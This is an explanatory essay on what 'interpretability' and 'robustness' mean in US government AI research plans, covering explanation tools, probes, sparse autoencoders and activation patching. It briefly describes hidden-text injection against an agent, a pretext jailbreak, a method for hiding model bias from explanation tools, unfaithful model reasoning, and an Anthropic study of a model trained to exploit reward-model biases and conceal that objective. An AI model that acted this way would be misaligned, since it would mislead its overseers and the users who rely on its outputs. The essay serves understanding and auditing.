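# What "interpretability" and "robustness" mean in government AI research plans

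## The two words and the documents that use them

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves as it does. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended when something changes. Governments fund research on both, and officials use each word for several different things. Interpretability can mean an explanation that a user can follow, or a scientist's account of what happens inside a model. Robustness can mean coping with unfamiliar data, an attacker, or a user who tries to persuade a chatbot to break its rules. These goals require different experiments and often different researchers.

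*America's AI Action Plan*, the national AI strategy the White House published in July 2025, uses both words in the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". "Control" broadly means keeping a system under human direction. Five sentences of argument and three recommendations follow the heading. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the strategy, reproduces them in full.

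The White House says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", where frontier systems are the most advanced ones. Engineers understand the general workings of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. The White House concludes that the country will get more out of AI in high-stakes national security work if researchers make breakthroughs on these problems.

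The plan's complaint is about understanding AI systems, but its justification for the research is about predicting them, and the two are less closely linked than the wording suggests. Understanding a system is one way to predict its behaviour, but long testing is another. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An agency that wanted only predictability could spend its whole budget on better tests and never look inside a model. Early readers of the plan focused on different halves of the argument. Breaking Defense's same-day report, *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, said the research was needed because even the builders of these systems do not really know how they work. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said it was needed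 because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes security work.

Under this heading, the White House recommends a technology development programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The programme would sit under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Two civilian bodies are to help: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The heading refers to "robustness" in general, but the recommendation covers only adversarial robustness, which is resistance to somebody who is trying to make the system fail. That leaves out failures that nobody causes on purpose, such as when a camera ices over or a form's layout changes.

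This is odd because the five sentences of argument never mention an adversary. They discuss the problem of unpredictability, and a system can be unpredictable when nobody is attacking it. The second recommendation, which asks for the same three topics to have priority in a forthcoming federal research plan, again omits "adversarial". The third proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The White House defines none of these terms.

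The drafters may have seen no difference worth marking. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, House Science Committee staff explain interpretability as understanding how AI systems work and robustness, more narrowly, as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. Others in Washington used "robustness" more broadly. The defence think tank CNAS (2025) paired it with reliability in advice on federal research a month before the plan appeared, and Vought and Kratsios (2025) used it in both senses within one paragraph of *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*.

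### What each kind of document can make happen

The effect of a loose word depends on the kind of document it appears in. A national strategy such as the Action Plan announces goals and assigns them to agencies, but it has little force of its own. Breaking Defense noted that the plan is not an executive order and that its roughly 19 items for the Defense Department are recommendations. Agencies may still act on them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found that a majority had made progress by late August 2026, even counting only publicly verifiable evidence. The recommendation to DARPA has led to AI Forge, a joint programme announced by NSF and DARPA. The research plan mentioned in the second recommendation is a narrower strategy. It will map federal research over three to five years and replace a 2023 version,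 according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), a notice from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research.

Budget memoranda are more closely tied to funding. Each year the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, and the White House science office tell agencies which research to favour. Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) describes the memorandum as a forecast of what agencies will invest in under the next budget request. Agencies have considerable discretion in following it. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, the memorandum for fiscal year 2028, Kratsios and Vought (2026) ask agencies to account for the guidance "as appropriate" when they submit their budgets. They are stricter about how agencies run their funding. Every agency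 with at least $3 billion in research budget authority has 90 days to file a plan of specific actions, such as new calls for proposals. But a memorandum cannot appropriate money, and the president's budget is a request to Congress. In *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee called a hearing for the day after Kratsios and Vought signed the memorandum, to examine the previous year's request.

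A solicitation is the document in which an agency invites research proposals and states how it will judge them. Its definitions affect who can apply, because a researcher whose work does not fit the wording must change the project or look elsewhere. Agencies also publish guides that describe the research they want. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), for example, sets out the problems that university teams should address in their proposals. DARPA intends to update it every six months, so what counts as a relevant project may change while the programme is running.

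Technical standards set out how to build, measure or describe something, and many are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is a voluntary guide of this type. In it, NIST warns that an organisation may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, and leaves the organisation to decide how to balance them in context. In NIST's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, European and American officials listed 65 terms, reasoning that technical standards need an agreed terminology. NIST's *Glossary* aims instead to make readers aware of the several meanings in use, without declaring one of them correct.

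According to the House Science Committee, Congress used the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to direct the White House science office to coordinate a national AI initiative, NSF to fund AI research and education, and NIST to write the risk framework. NIST therefore had to produce the framework, although following it is voluntary. Legislators can also place duties directly on companies that build or use AI, and lawyers and courts then argue over what any vague words in the law mean.

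### Models, data and alignment

The rest of the vocabulary is easier to follow with a hypothetical example, in which a military logistics office uses a language-model agent to draft supply orders. The agent reads stock records, suppliers' catalogues and requests from units, then fills in an order form. A supply officer reads the draft and either signs it or sends it back. The office has set the agent to refuse any order for ammunition that lacks an authorisation code.

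An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a program that relies on a language model to carry out complex tasks that need planning and outside tools. That is one of the definitions the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gives in its online glossary. The model itself is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Nobody types the weights in. They come from training, which for a language model starts with a huge body of text:

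1. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word.
2. The training program compares the prediction with what actually came next and measures the error.
3. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.
4. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to a particular job. No programmer writes a rule such as "if stock is below ten, reorder". Whatever rules the model follows are spread across the weights, so people can build a model without knowing how it reaches an answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls such systems black boxes that developers grow more than they build.

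Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Test data are examples that developers hold back to check the model on cases it has not seen. Suppose the logistics office has 10,000 past orders. It fine-tunes the model on 9,000 of them and keeps 1,000 for testing, and the model drafts 970 of those correctly. The office can claim 97% accuracy, but only for orders that resemble the past 10,000. The test does not measure how accurate the model would be during a war, with a new supplier or when a clerk has bad intentions.

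Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The logistics office wants units to get what they need, but its training data record only which orders officers signed. A model could instead learn to draft orders that officers will sign without asking questions. The two aims usually produce the same form, so the office could not tell from a good test score which one the model had learned. The Chief Digital and AI Office defines alignment more loosely, as a measure of whether a model's behaviour and outputs represent human preferences or values.

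### Five meanings

The same glossary shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It has no entry for interpretability. Its entry for explainability combines two separate requirements, that individual users find the reasons for an output meaningful and that those reasons reflect the process that generated it. The Chief Digital and AI Office defines robust AI as AI that both withstands significant changes in real-world input data and repels adversarial attacks. Another entry, for "distributional robustness", concerns fairer treatment of rare categories. Jailbreaks have a separate entry, which defines them as methods that cause a model to override its safeguards.

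The table separates the five meanings that matter most for research funding.

| The question asked | Who asks it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanations for users:** what are the reasons for this output, in terms I can follow? | The person who must act on the output, or someone whom it affects | The explanation matches what caused the output, and people decide better with it than without it |
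| **Knowledge of internal workings:** which computations inside the model cause this behaviour? | Researchers, developers, outside evaluators | A claim about an internal cause correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter that part of the model |
| **Reliability when conditions change:** does the system still work on data unlike its training and test data? | Engineers, test officers, buyers | Performance stays close to the test result, or the system signals that it is out of its depth |
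| **Resistance to deliberate attack:** can somebody make the system fail on purpose? | Security teams | Performance holds against attackers who know the defences and adapt, within stated limits on what they can do |
| **Resistance to jailbreaks:** can a user obtain output that the developer set the model to refuse? | Developers' misuse teams, government testers | The model keeps refusing what it should and still helps with legitimate requests |

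Suppose a military unit asks for 40 generator filters and an AI agent in the logistics office drafts an order for 400. The supply officer, who has to decide whether to sign it, asks why. The agent replies that the unit is moving to the desert, where sand clogs filters quickly. This is an explanation for a user, and it may well satisfy her. A researcher who asks the same question wants to know what computation inside the model produced the number. He might find that the model copied the quantity from last year's order and that the desert played no part, in which case the explanation given to the officer would be false, even though it was clear and sensible.

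The robustness questions concern what might change around the agent. An honest supplier might start listing filters by the carton of ten instead of singly. An agent that learned from the old catalogue may then order ten times too many, and whether it notices the change is a question of reliability under changed conditions. A dishonest supplier raises the question of deliberate attack, since he could hide text in his catalogue that steers the agent towards his own products, or slip doctored records into the past orders on which the office trains its model.

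Jailbreaks are also attacks, but the attacker has a different goal. The dishonest supplier wants the agent to do its job badly. Suppose instead that a clerk wants ammunition without a code and tells the agent that the order is only for a training exercise. He needs a correct, complete form for an order the agent should have refused, so a more accurate agent would give him a better form. A filter that strips hidden text out of catalogues might stop the supplier, but it would do nothing about the clerk or the cartons of ten.

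## Interpretability as explanations for the people who use a system

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, seeks work that would help end users who depend on an AI system's decisions and therefore need to understand the reasons for them. Examples include an intelligence analyst who has to know why an algorithm picked out certain activity for investigation, and a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

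DARPA saw the lack of explanations as a side effect of machine learning's success. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print those steps as an explanation. Machine learning worked much better but did not produce readable steps. DARPA wanted new methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the results.

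A user who trusts a system "appropriately" relies on it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An explanation that exposes a bad recommendation therefore succeeds even though it lowers the user's trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress briefing by the programme's manager, lists questions a user might ask about a system, including why it did what it did, when it fails and how to correct an error.

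### What officials count as an explanation

NIST later broke the idea into parts. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for any system that somebody intends or requires to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
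- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

The agent told the officer that it had ordered 400 filters because of the desert, and she understood that reason. Its answer therefore satisfied "explanation" and "meaningful", but if the agent had actually copied last year's order, the answer failed on "explanation accuracy".

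Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If the unit does need four hundred filters, the agent made a good decision but explained it falsely. An agent might also explain a bad decision accurately, for example by reporting that it copied last year's figure when that figure was a typing error. That report would be far more useful to the officer than a convincing but false explanation.

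Making an explanation clearer can make it less accurate. A neuroscientist explains a finding in detail to a colleague but only in outline to an undergraduate. A tornado warning barely explains why forecasters issued it, but a longer warning might lead to deaths. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow different levels of detail. This is sensible, but it lets a developer defend an explanation with very little detail as suited to its audience.

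Two years later, NIST defined "explainability" and "interpretability" separately in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST adds that explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. For the filter order, explainability would cover how the agent combined stock records with past orders, and interpretability would cover whether "400" is a forecast of need, an upper limit or a copy of an old number.

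The distinction between interpretability and explainability comes from psychology. NIST (2021) argued, from experiments on how people interpret numbers and comprehend what they read, that the two are separate requirements for machine learning systems. Many researchers use the words the other way round. Those who study a model's internal computations call their field mechanistic interpretability, although its subject is close to what NIST calls explainability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly, and contrasts them with black boxes that need a separate explanation. Phillips and colleagues, writing for NIST, use "self-interpretable models" in much the same way, so NIST has used the word in both senses. A 2025 CSET review found that researchers describe the two ideas in varying ways and do not clearly distinguish them.

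The definition of "interpretability" in a research call affects which proposals qualify. If an agency used NIST's definition, a psychologist could qualify with a study of how loan officers read a risk score, without examining a model's internal workings. An agency that meant the study of those internal workings would probably reject her proposal.

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) writes a version of this idea into law for high-risk AI systems. Providers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. If a bank buys software to score borrowers, the software's developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the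 safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems built only for military purposes, so the supply officer could not invoke it.

"Interpret" here means roughly what NIST means by it, since the bank has to know what a score means and what it does not. Nobody has to identify the computation that produced the score. Providers must also supply instructions for use, with information that is concise, complete, correct and clear, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several points that these instructions must cover, including information that helps to explain an output. That information is required only "where applicable", so a provider with good documentation might comply without using such a technique. Article 13 does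 not entitle the borrower whom the bank turns down to any information, because she is not a deployer, but Article 86 gives some people in her position a right to an explanation of the decision.

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed official documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that policies often rest on coarse notions of what an explanation is. They suggest this is because officials treat explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a valid explanation of an algorithm. Article 13 is similarly coarse, since it states what the deployer should be able to do but not what evidence would show that the deployer can do it.

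### How feature attribution divides the credit

Much of the research under this heading concerns feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among its inputs. SHAP, a popular tool, does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Phillips and colleagues explain that in SHAP the input features are the players and the system's output is the payoff.

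Suppose the logistics office runs a second model that scores how likely each draft order is to contain a mistake, from 0 to 1. The model looks at two factors, an unusually large quantity (A) and a supplier the office has not used before (B). The score is 0.2 with neither factor, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The filter order has both, so the officer sees 0.9 and asks why.

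The score has risen by 0.7 from its starting point, and the method has to divide that rise between A and B. The difficulty is that a factor's contribution depends on what is already there. The Shapley method deals with this by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging the results:

| Order in which the factors enter | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
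| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.25** |

A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.25, which add up to 0.7 as they should. For any number of factors *n*, the credit for factor *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the full set of factors, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's score when only the factors in *S* are present. The bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. With two factors there are four scores to look up. With twenty there are 1,048,576, so in practice software often estimates the answer from a sample.

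The officer might reasonably use these numbers to estimate the score if she switched to a familiar supplier. Subtracting B's 0.25 from 0.9 gives 0.65, but the model's score for A alone is 0.5. Her estimate is too high because the two factors reinforce each other. A alone adds 0.3, B alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.3. The Shapley method splits that further 0.3 evenly between the two factors, so she cannot tell from their numbers that it exists.

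A more elaborate version of the method reports joint effects separately and would give her 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for the pair. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, discusses a theorem that this version faithfully recovers certain readable models if it covers groups as large as the largest group of factors that interact in the model. That is easy for two factors, but a deep network may have interactions among thousands of features, and a list of every combination would be no easier to read than the network. The short list is therefore most reliable when the model is so simple that the user hardly needs the list.

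The office also has to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". SHAP compares each feature with a default value, which the office could take from last year's average order, an empty form or a typical order from the same unit. These choices can produce different credits for the same order and model.

Another tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that approximates its behaviour near the original input. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision. If the office holds back any order that scores above 0.6, the officer could learn that this one would have gone through if the supplier had been familiar. That explanation is correct and probably more useful to her than the figures 0.45 and 0.25.

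### What DARPA's programme tested

DARPA left the choice of tools open, and its solicitation gave three example strategies. Teams could modify deep learning so that it learned features people could name, use methods whose results are readable from the start, such as lists of if-then rules, or treat any existing model as a black box and infer a simpler one from its behaviour. LIME takes the third approach. Some work on models' internals fitted the first strategy, and DARPA cited earlier research that visualised the layers of image-recognition networks. But each team building a system had to deliver an explanation interface along with its model, and DARPA ruled out research unrelated to explaining models to end users.

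Several of the programme's contractors would build explainable systems, and at least one other would gather psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model to predict which explanations would work. The government supplied its own evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, teams would demonstrate their systems on problems they had proposed. In the 30-month second phase, they would face common problems. One set of problems involved picking out events of interest in video and other data, and the other involved the decisions of a simulated autonomous vehicle or similar system.

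The planned evaluation put a user in front of the system and gave her work to do:

1. A team receives a problem area and training data, and trains an explainable model.
2. It joins the model to its explanation interface.
3. A user carries out tasks while the system recommends or acts, and explains itself.
4. The evaluator measures how accurate the model is and how far the explanations help the user to understand and manage it.
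5. The evaluator runs existing machine learning methods with a basic interface, as a baseline for comparison.

DARPA treated how to measure explanations as a research problem in its own right. Its measures included user satisfaction, task performance, trust and the user's mental model, which is the user's own picture of how the system behaves. An evaluator can test a mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do next. These measures can diverge, since an officer may like the explanations she receives and still be unable to predict when the agent will go wrong. DARPA wrote that users would ideally be able to find and correct a system's mistakes, but it doubted that most current methods could support this.

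The research ran from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' performance less reliably. They helped only when the task was hard enough for help to make a difference, and the mental effort of reading them could get in the way. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases.

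The preference for explanations is the weakest of these results, because a fluent but false explanation can raise satisfaction more easily than any other measure. The result about wrong answers is more encouraging, since appropriate trust requires catching bad recommendations. It also suggests that buyers who add explanations to every routine order will take up officers' attention where explanations help least.

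Few researchers have tested explanations as DARPA planned to. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* describes a review of papers on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. CSET identified five ways of evaluating explanations: case studies, comparisons between systems, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. Researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness, which check whether they built the system to their own specification, over tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works for the people it is meant to serve. Recommendation systems are low-stakes, so this balance may not hold for medicine or defence. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports a similar pattern. The laboratory's broad literature study found that most explainable AI systems lack validation with people.

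### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A plausible explanation convinces its audience, while a faithful explanation matches what caused the output. Critics of this line of work argue that researchers have become good at producing plausible explanations without ensuring that they are faithful, so users will trust systems more without having any better reason to.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how explanations affect people's judgement. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than people or AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, which is nearly the opposite of appropriate trust.

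Other experiments show how a developer could exploit this. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on tools such as LIME, which query a model with altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real data, so Slack and colleagues wrapped a biased model in a program that detects them and answers them by a different rule. A contractor could use this method to hide that his order-drafting model favours his own products. The model would favour them on every real order but choose by price alone whenever a query looked like a probe, so the explanation would cite price. Aïvodji and colleagues hid unfairness in another way, by building readable models that closely imitate an unfair one while appearing much fairer.

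Both attacks need someone who means to deceive, but Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found unfaithful explanations without any such intent. They gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. That reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The rate may well differ in later models, but the experiment shows why the officer cannot settle the matter by asking the agent to explain itself, since the explanation is another output of the same model.

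Rudin replies that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She would allow a black box only after someone had shown that no interpretable model could match its accuracy. DARPA's solicitation, by contrast, described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Rudin denies that the tension is general, and she may well be right about a model that checks orders by a handful of factors. A short list of rules might work as well, and the officer could read all of it. Her advice is less useful for the agent that drafts the orders, because nobody knows how to write a readable list of rules that does what a large language model does.

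Other researchers keep the opaque model and test the explanation. Phillips and colleagues review several such tests for saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. Samek and colleagues deleted the supposedly important pixels step by step and measured how far the classifier's score fell. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score might fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the pixels and retraining the system before measuring its accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of different networks, including ones whose weights they had scrambled, and found that some methods produced much the same picture either way. Such a picture cannot be describing what the network learned, even if it looks convincing. These tests can rule out bad explanations more easily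 than they can prove a good one. Researchers who study a model's internal workings go further by altering its computations.

There is also evidence that Bansal and colleagues' result depends on the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people ignore explanations when checking one takes as much effort as doing the work. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify, as a highlighted route through the maze does. The equivalent for the officer would be a link to the stock record behind the figure of 400, which she could check, unlike a paragraph about sand.

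Some defenders point out that people are no better at explaining themselves. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychology research and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. Forensic scientists, whose job includes explaining evidence to juries, often mislead or confuse them. This is a fair argument against demanding perfection from machines, but it doesn't much help the officer. The officer can phone a human clerk's supervisor, look up the clerk's record and question the clerk again next week, whereas one AI agent may draft thousands of orders with the same hidden fault.

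### Proofs, and explanations that fit the listener

Two 2026 projects approach explanation in nearly opposite ways. DARPA, which asks for "operational interpretability" in its AI Forge programme, seeks explanations in the form of logical proofs in another programme, CLARA. A proof moves from stated premises to a conclusion in steps that each follow a fixed rule, so a computer can check every step. If the logistics system reached its order by proof, the explanation might be that the unit has 40 generators, regulations require one spare filter for each, and the unit has no spares, so it should order 40. This explanation is faithful because the steps that justify the order also produced it. In that respect, CLARA returns to the readable reasoning whose loss DARPA officials regretted in 2016.

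A proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. If a learned model misread the request and supplied the premise that the unit has 400 generators, the system would produce a valid proof that it should order 400 filters. Anyone relying on the proof still has to check where its premises came from. A proof can also have more steps than anyone will read, in which case it satisfies "explanation accuracy" but not "meaningful".

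TRAILS, a university institute for trustworthy AI funded by NSF and NIST, has awarded a seed grant for research on tailoring explanations to people's worldviews. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* makes the more familiar argument that developers, domain experts, users and regulators need different explanations, partly because their fields have different norms and ways of making decisions. Tailoring explanations to worldviews goes further, because two people in the same job may find different reasons persuasive.

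Fitting an explanation to the listener's outlook is not dishonest in itself. A model may have weighed both the cost of an order and the risk of running out, and a truthful system could stress the cost to one officer and the risk to another. But a listener is also likely not to question an explanation chosen to suit her outlook. A study that measured only how many people accepted the explanation could not show whether they understood the system better or had just been persuaded. It would have to include cases in which the AI is wrong and count how often people given fitted explanations notice.

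## Interpretability as knowledge of a model's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that cause it. A finding can be correct even if no supply officer would understand it. When the agent orders 400 filters and mentions the desert, a researcher in this field sets that explanation aside and looks for the calculations that produced the number. Feature attribution only divides credit among the inputs, without examining what happens between input and output.

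Companies, non-profit groups and universities all work on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), includes contributions from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns that list into a score for each token it could write next. Mechanistic interpretability is largely the study of these lists at the stages between input and output.

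The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. Suppose she wants to know whether the agent's model internally distinguishes urgent requests from routine ones:

1. She collects 1,000 requests and labels each one urgent or routine.
2. She runs most of them through the model and records the activations at one layer.
3. She fits a rule that multiplies each activation by some number, adds up the results and classes the request as urgent if the total passes a threshold.
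4. She tests the rule on the requests she held back.

Probes take little enough compute to run on every request an agent receives. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. But each probe covers only one concept, which somebody has to choose in advance. A probe may also recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out. For example, the agent's activations could perfectly separate urgent requests from routine ones even if the quantity on the form depended on something else.

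A researcher who does not know which concepts to look for could start with individual neurons, the units that produce many of a model's activations. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when his company, Anthropic, tried this on language models, it found that some neurons corresponded to one recognisable concept, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

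A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle the combinations. It translates a list of activations, *h*, into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

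$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises using many entries of *f* at once. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Each entry of *f* is called a feature, meaning a pattern inside the model rather than an input, as in SHAP. The researcher names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or has another AI system name it.

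Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these are probably a small fraction of them. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

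### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a group of features that together carry out part of a computation. Amodei gives the example of a model answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate "Austin".

An attribution graph is a diagram of the connections between a model's features on a single prompt. A researcher lists the features that are active on the prompt and treats the model as approximately linear around it. She then calculates how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one, and drops the weak links. The graph depends on these approximations and on how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, so she still has to test it by intervening in the model. The work is also slow. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a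 small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

The standard way to intervene is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the researcher suspects that the agent copied the figure of 400 filters from last year's order. She prepares two versions of the request that are identical, including the move to the desert, except that last year's record lists 400 filters in the clean version and 90 in the corrupted version. She measures the model's score for writing "400" minus its score for writing "90".

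1. She runs the clean version and saves the activations. The measure is 3.0.
2. She runs the corrupted version. The measure is −1.0.
3. She runs the corrupted version again, but overwrites the activations of one internal component with those she saved from the clean run. The measure is now 2.0.

The component's share of the difference is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 75\%$$

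These scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.0 means the model is about 20 times as likely to write "400" as "90", and a difference of −1.0 means it is nearly three times as likely to write "90". Restoring one component therefore took the model from favouring "90" to being about seven times as likely to write "400", although the record it was given still listed 90.

The fall from 3.0 to −1.0 shows that the agent relies on last year's figure, which the supply officer could have discovered by editing the record herself. Patching also shows that most of the information about the old order passes through this component, so a developer could monitor the component or try to change it.

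The percentages recovered by different components need not add up to 100%. A second component might recover 60% even though the first recovered 75%, because one passes the information on to the other. The model may also have a backup route for that information. If the researcher copies the component's corrupted activations into the clean run and the measure falls only from 3.0 to 2.5, the model can mostly do without that component. She has also tested only one pair of requests, and the model might rely on other components if the stock record were laid out differently.

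### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could use such tools to find a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective from users. One supposed bias favoured recipes that contain chocolate, so the model tended to add chocolate to recipes. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

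Three of the teams found it. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to expose it through conversation with the model. The fourth team, which could only query the model much as a customer would, did not find it. Amodei wrote of an exercise of this kind at Anthropic that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

Not telling the teams what to look for makes this a much better test than a demonstration in which researchers look for something they already know is there. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective by including documents about the supposed biases in that data. If a goal emerged from training without anyone intending it, there would probably be no such documents to find.

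### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. It turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a list of words that they make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation works as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 text samples, calculate how a tiny change in the activations at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones.
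2. Average the results into a single matrix, $J_\ell$.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which converts activations into word scores.
4. Sort the words by score and read the top of the list.

In symbols,

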